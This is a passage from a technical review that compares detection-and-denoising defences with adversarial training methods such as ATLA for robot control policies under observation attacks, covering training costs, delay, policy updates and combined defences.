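For a robot that is seldom attacked, detection and denoising give a higher or practically equal expected return. Ant is the exception if the attacker knows which attack works best, since ATLA then has the higher expected return once 8% of episodes are attacked. The calculation also weights every lost point equally. If a single fall can destroy the robot, its owner may care more about the worst case than the average, and ATLA usually has the better worst case for PPO policies.

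### What each defence costs

Neither paper fully reports the resources its method needs. The table combines the figures they report with requirements that follow from how the methods work.

| Cost | Detector and denoiser | ATLA | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 10 million, or 20 million for Ant and Humanoid, plus the policy's original training | 5 million, or 10 million for Ant, and possibly twice that | Reported |
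| Attack computation | A search for every attacked copy of an observation | Training of the adversary | Reported, without times |
| Networks to train | Detector and denoiser, plus a Q-function for PPO | Policy and adversary, each with a value network | Reported |
| Extra delay per control step | Up to two recurrent networks | None beyond the policy itself | Inferred |
| Change of policy | New recordings, detector and denoiser | New training run | Inferred |
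| Change of attack budget | New attacked copies, denoiser and threshold | New training run | Inferred |
| Falls during training | Few while recording | Many | Inferred |

The defence does not save environment steps. On the four tasks they share, ATLA's training takes as many steps as the recordings of Xiong and colleagues if ATLA's published totals leave out the adversary's steps, and half as many if the totals include them. Anyone without a trained policy also has to train one first, which took 2 million steps for ordinary PPO on Hopper in the 2021 paper.

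Recording 20 million observations on a physical robot would take about 278 hours of walking at 0.05 seconds per step, the length of an Ant step in the Farama Foundation's documentation. Xiong and colleagues do not test whether a smaller recording would be enough.

Other robust training methods need fewer steps than ATLA. Sun and colleagues consider adversary training a likely bottleneck in ATLA, and tested PA-ATLA with just 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 5 million on Ant. They concluded that PA-ATLA produces robust policies faster when computing power is limited. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) attributes some of the waste in alternating training to the adversary learning from runs of a policy that keeps changing. WocaR trains no adversary, so the detector and denoiser have no advantage over it in how much data they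 need.

The published ATLA results also took far more training than a single run. One Hopper result comes from 21 policies trained for 5 million steps each, or 105 million steps in total. A user could train just one policy, but its robustness might be well below the reported median. The detector and denoiser may also vary between training runs, since Xiong and colleagues note that the best alarm threshold can change each time they train a detector. They don't report how much the defended returns vary.

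### Delay and computing time

Xiong and colleagues do not report training times or the delay at each control step. The detector runs at every step, and the denoiser also has a memory, so a simple implementation would run both networks each time. ATLA adds no computation to the policy's own, although its best version needs a recurrent policy.

The closest measurement comes from Sun and Zheng, who timed their recurrent state estimator in a small navigation task on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. The complete agent ran at 192 steps per second, or about 5.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 607 steps per second for an agent trained with the smoothness penalty. Their agent keeps 30 estimates of the state and compares actions across all of them, which takes more computation than one pass through two small GRUs. Its step time would still fit within Hopper's 8-millisecond control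 step, so delay is unlikely to rule out a recurrent defence on similar hardware. Delay could still rule out diffusion denoisers, given their speeds in Atari games.

A denoiser can add little training time to an existing policy. In Pong, Sun and Zheng's diffusion model took 1.5 hours to train, while an ordinary DQN policy took 18. Robust training took 38 hours with the smoothness penalty and 50 with WocaR. The filtered policy was also far more robust to large pixel attacks. The short training time does not make up for the filter's weakness against SHIFT, and these times come from a video game rather than a robot.

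### Changes to the policy and the risk of damage

A detector learns what one policy's unattacked runs look like. If an engineer retrains the robot to walk with a different gait, the detector may flag correct observations, and the denoiser may replace them with readings that fit the old gait. The attacked copies in the denoiser's training data also depend on the old policy. A full update would therefore require another 10 or 20 million clean observations, which could take more steps than repeating ATLA. Frequent policy updates weaken the case for this defence, unless the new policy moves enough like the old one for the existing recordings to still apply.

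Detection and denoising is easier to adapt than ATLA when the expected attack budget changes. The engineer can compute larger perturbations from the same recordings, train a new denoiser and adjust the threshold while the robot is idle. With ATLA, the policy has to be retrained. In Walker2d, doubling the budget seems to have left ATLA with a policy trained for weaker attacks.

The main argument for detection and denoising over adversarial training is that a robot can be damaged when it trains under attack. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same concern about adversarial training on physical systems. But Xiong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both worked in simulation, and neither group counted falls, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

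The benefit also covers only part of a robot's training, since a robot without a trained policy will still fall during ordinary training. If engineers can train the first policy in a simulator, they can usually run ATLA there too, so no real robot has to fall in either case. The safety argument is therefore strongest when a working policy already exists and no simulator is accurate enough for adversarial training. Clean recordings from the real robot may then be the only safe source of data.

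### Comparisons with newer robust training

ATLA is no longer the strongest baseline. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* reports results for ATLA and PA-ATLA at the 2021 budgets, including returns under the newer attack PA-AD. For three tasks, the table shows ATLA's lowest return in the 2021 paper and both methods' lowest returns when the attacks include PA-AD.

| Task | ATLA, 2021 attacks | ATLA, with PA-AD | PA-ATLA, with PA-AD |
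|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |

In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on HalfCheetah, the defended PPO policy's lowest return was 3,765, below ATLA's 4,617. ATLA earned only 2,576 under the newer PA-AD attack, so the comparison overstates ATLA's worst-case return. It may also overstate the defended policy's, which Xiong and colleagues did not test against PA-AD. Without that test, the defended policy cannot be called more robust just because 3,765 is higher than 2,576.

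No later paper appears to compare a recurrent detector and denoiser with PA-ATLA, WocaR or newer robust training on the same continuous-control tasks. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 17 robust algorithms using 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. It includes ATLA with and without the smoothness penalty, but no defence that detects or denoises altered observations. It found that the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best.

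When Luu and colleagues trained policies on recorded data, the smoothness penalty lost nearly all of its lead over vector quantisation on Hopper and Ant. Quantisation scored 67.2 on Walker2d, 41.4 on Hopper and 67.5 on Ant, while the penalty scored 65.5, 41.2 and 70.3. In their other 2024 paper, with Kang, they also tried an autoencoder-style denoiser on MuJoCo robots and judged vector quantisation the best transformation.

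Yang and Xu's tests of DMBP allow a rough comparison between a diffusion denoiser and a robust policy. On the expert Hopper dataset, under the minimum-Q attack, an ordinary TD3+BC policy scored 95.7 with the denoiser, while RORL, a robustly trained policy, scored 79.8 without it. This is a single case with a weak attack, and the policies differ in more than their robustness.

In image-based control tasks from the world-model benchmark *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues found that two simple filters, JPEG compression and median filtering, recovered part of the performance lost to attacks not designed to account for them. The filters worked better in tasks where a robot arm handles objects, because the table and the goal stay recognisable in a degraded image. Recovery was lowest in a task that requires balancing a pole, where small visual details matter. Hopping and walking also depend on balance,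 so a filter's success with a robot arm may not predict how well it would work for a legged robot.

### Using both defences together

Denoising and robust training can be combined. The denoiser reduces the error in the observation, and robust training reduces the policy's reaction to the error that remains. In the earlier two-number example, the denoiser alone cut the largest shift in the action from 0.7 to 0.21, halving the policy's weights alone cut it to 0.35, and doing both cut it to 0.105. The smoother policy that robust training produces also limits the damage when the detector misses an attack, though it still usually performs worse than a standard policy on correct observations.

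Experiments support combining vector quantisation with the smoothness penalty, but quantisation adds less when a policy already has the penalty. In Luu and colleagues' five tasks, it raised the robustness score by an average of 11 points for ordinary policies and about 3 points for policies with the penalty. On Ant, with policies trained on recorded data, it added 7 points to the penalty's score, while on Hopper it added nothing. The combination took 59% more time per training iteration than ordinary SAC, and almost all of the extra time came from the penalty.

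Combining defences can also reduce performance. Under the Q-function attack on the inverted pendulum, the ordinary policy scored 69.3. Quantisation alone raised the score to 95.0, the smoothness penalty alone lowered it to 62.5, and the two together lowered it to 59.8. Luu and colleagues suggest that the penalty was already harming the policy in this task. Engineers would therefore need to test each defence alone before assuming that adding a second one helps.

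In Sun and Zheng's navigation task, adding the cautious policy to the state estimator raised the score from 46 to 176. The cautious policy alone scored −71. In Pong, adding the cautious policy to the diffusion model made almost no difference. A robust policy seems most useful when the denoiser doesn't have enough information to recover the true observation.

Xiong and colleagues did not combine their detector and denoiser with an ATLA policy. Doing so might help with Ant under the Q-function attack, where their PPO policy did worst and ATLA did fairly well. But an ATLA policy trains on altered observations throughout, and its best version keeps a memory of them. A detector would feed it a mixture of true and denoised observations that did not occur in its training. The combination would also lose the defence's main safety advantage, because the policy would have to train under attack. A smoothness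 penalty such as SA-PPO's would not require training under attack, since it computes its perturbations on stored states.
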